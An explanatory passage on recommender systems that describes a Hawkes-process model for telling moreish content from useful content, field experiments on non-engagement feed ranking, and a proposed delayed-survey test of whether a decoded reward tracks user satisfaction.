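In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) try to separate the two reasons users return. Like Kleinberg and colleagues, they distinguish an impulsive system 1, which responds to how moreish an item is, from a reflective system 2, which responds to how useful it is. Their central assumption is that both qualities bring people back, but the pull of moreish content fades faster.

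They model visits with a *Hawkes process*, in which each event temporarily raises the chance of further events. Seismologists use it for earthquakes and their aftershocks. A user's visit rate at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ [ α₁β₁e^(−β₁(t−t′)) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂(t−t′)) ]

where the sum covers all earlier visits t′. The base rate μ doesn't depend on content. For each earlier visit, α₁ is the number of further visits that its moreishness directly triggers on average, and α₂ is the number that its usefulness triggers. The decay rates β₁ and β₂ determine how quickly the two effects fade, with β₁ larger than β₂.

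The table uses the decay rates from their simulations, 4 and 1, and measures time in days. The moreish session has α₁ = 0.4 and α₂ = 0.1, and the useful session has the reverse.

| Increase in daily visit rate | Moreish session | Useful session |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately afterwards | 1.70 | 0.80 |
| After one day | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| After two days | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Total extra visits triggered | 0.5 | 0.5 |

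Both sessions trigger half an extra visit on average, so counting visits can't distinguish them, and the model instead uses when the visits happen. It describes each item by a list of known features and estimates which features lead each user to return quickly and which lead them to return later. A recommender can then rank items by estimated usefulness alone.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that unlimited data would determine both sets of preferences. The proof requires the two decay rates to differ and the sessions to cover the full range of item features. It also assumes that what the platform shows doesn't depend on when the user visited before. Most recommenders break this last condition because they update their model of a user after every visit.

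This model ties the decoded reward to value by assuming that value lasts longer than temptation. The data could show that users' returns have a fast and a slow component, but not that the slow one is usefulness. Agarwal and colleagues say they don't model long-term addiction. If someone's compulsion to check an app lasted for months, the method would count it as value.

The researchers tested the method only on simulated users whose visits followed the model. For these users, ranking by estimated usefulness provided much more useful content than ranking by engagement. The method also seems to need a lot of data. The researchers divided one user's history into samples of 1,000 sessions and trained on 16 samples at a time, so someone who opens an app ten times a day would need more than four years to produce one batch. They suggest pooling data from users who behave alike, which would help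 if the platform can identify which users those are.

Two experiments in the workshop paper support the idea that value shows up slowly. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group. Facebook did the opposite for a random group of users, removing some of the terms that penalise clickbait and other low-quality posts. Their activity was slightly higher after a month but lower after two years. In both cases, a two-week test would have favoured the worse feed.

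But ranking by engagement also brings people back. Twitter kept a group of users on a chronological feed starting in 2016, and a 2022 paper found that they saw about 38% fewer tweets per day than other users. A platform that treats return visits as proof of value would therefore be assuming that its engagement-based ranking is good for people, which is what it was trying to find out.

### Feeds that rank by other goals

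The 2023 Twitter audit only simulated ranking by stated preferences. Platforms that use predicted survey answers usually add them to an engagement formula, as Meta does. When Facebook added predictions of whether a post was "worth your time" to its ranking of political content in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12% in a 15-day test.

Companies worry that they would lose users if they moved further from engagement. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) report the largest independent test of this in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They randomly assigned 9,386 people in the United States to their normal feeds or one of five alternatives, using a browser extension that changed what people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X. The trial ran from September 2024 to February 2025. One alternative moved compassionate or well-reasoned posts up and insults and outrage down. Another added news from 95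 credible outlets with different political leanings, and a third replaced some political posts with ones that contradicted stereotypes about the two parties.

The table gives the average effect of all five alternatives.

| Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|
| Hostility between party supporters (index) | −0.027 SD |
| Self-reported experience on the platforms (index) | −0.038 SD |
| Time on Facebook | −0.37 minutes per day |
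| Time on Reddit | −0.20 minutes per day |
| Time on X | +0.32 minutes per day |

The fear of losing users was mostly unfounded, since the changes in time spent were small and one was positive. But people reported slightly worse experiences. The news feed and the stereotype feed accounted for most of this decline, while the feed that ranked insults lower reduced hostility and had no significant effect on experience. Stray and colleagues can't say why the other two did worse. They suggest that people may dislike negative news and posts that contradict their views, or may have missed seeing the posts that these feeds replaced.

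The researchers chose the goals in this trial. For one feed, a language model judged which posts average Republicans and average Democrats would both find valuable, and nobody asked the participants. Reducing hostility may be worth a small loss of satisfaction, but a company that reported only the drop in hostility could describe the feed as better for users when users disagreed. The trial also covered only desktop browsers, and most people use social media mainly on their phones, so changing every feed might have larger effects.

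Satisfaction with a whole platform is hard to change by any method. Facebook's large change in 2018 to favour comments and other social interactions increased the number of people reporting the highest satisfaction by 0.5%. Broader measures such as well-being typically change by less than 0.05 standard deviations in trials of one to six months. A test of whether a decoder tracks satisfaction is therefore more likely to be conclusive if it measures satisfaction with particular items.

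### A test for a decoded reward

A suitable test would ask users about randomly chosen recommendations some time after they saw them and keep the answers out of training. No published test of IGL has done this.

In perhaps one slot in a hundred, the service shows **a random item** from its catalogue, after removing anything harmful. Every kind of item then has a known chance of appearing, including kinds the current policy would never choose. The system records the user's reaction and the decoded reward as usual.

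**Delayed questions.** A day or a week after a user sees an item, the service shows her its thumbnail and asks whether she is glad to have seen it, with "I don't remember" as one of the answers. Immediate questions, like Meta's, are easier to answer, but people answer them while the item still has their attention. The service can randomise the delay to compare the answers. If people rate some items highly at once and poorly a week later, the immediate answers partly reflect impulse.

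To check whether the users who answer are representative, the service can offer a random subset of users a small payment to respond. If the results change as the response rate rises, the unpaid answers come from an unrepresentative group.

Survey answers can be compared with both the decoded reward and engagement. The most informative items are those on which the answers and the decoded reward disagree. In the earlier example with ten items, the decoder ranked the arousing item A above item B, although B satisfied the user four times as often. A few dozen delayed survey answers about each item would reverse that order. A more general check is whether the decoded reward still predicts the answers among items with the same clicks and viewing time. If it doesn't, it adds no information about satisfaction beyond what engagement already provides.

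Smaller differences take more data to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting that one group of items satisfies 55% of people and another 50%, the service needs about 1,600 answers per group. At a 2% response rate, it would have to send about 80,000 surveys per group, which is feasible for a large platform but not for a small one.

The service should test the decoder on random items and again after optimisation, because the new policy may favour items that the decoder misjudges. For the second test, it can randomly assign users to the old or new policy and send them delayed surveys about what they saw. If the decoded reward is 10% higher under the new policy but the survey answers are the same, the policy has improved its score without satisfying more people.

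Survey answers used to judge a decoder must stay out of training and out of the routine choice between versions. If engineers try twenty decoders and keep the one that agrees best with the survey, part of its lead will be luck, and after enough rounds they will be optimizing for the survey itself. They can still train a model on survey answers, as Meta does, but then they need a separate sample, preferably with a different question, to judge the result.

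Outside researchers could run part of this test. Piccardi and colleagues reranked feeds on X without the company's cooperation, and Stray and colleagues recorded 84 million reactions while putting a weekly survey question in participants' feeds. But their extension started from the 30 to 50 posts that each platform had already selected, so a random choice among these would still be limited by that selection, and only the platform can draw from everything it might have shown.
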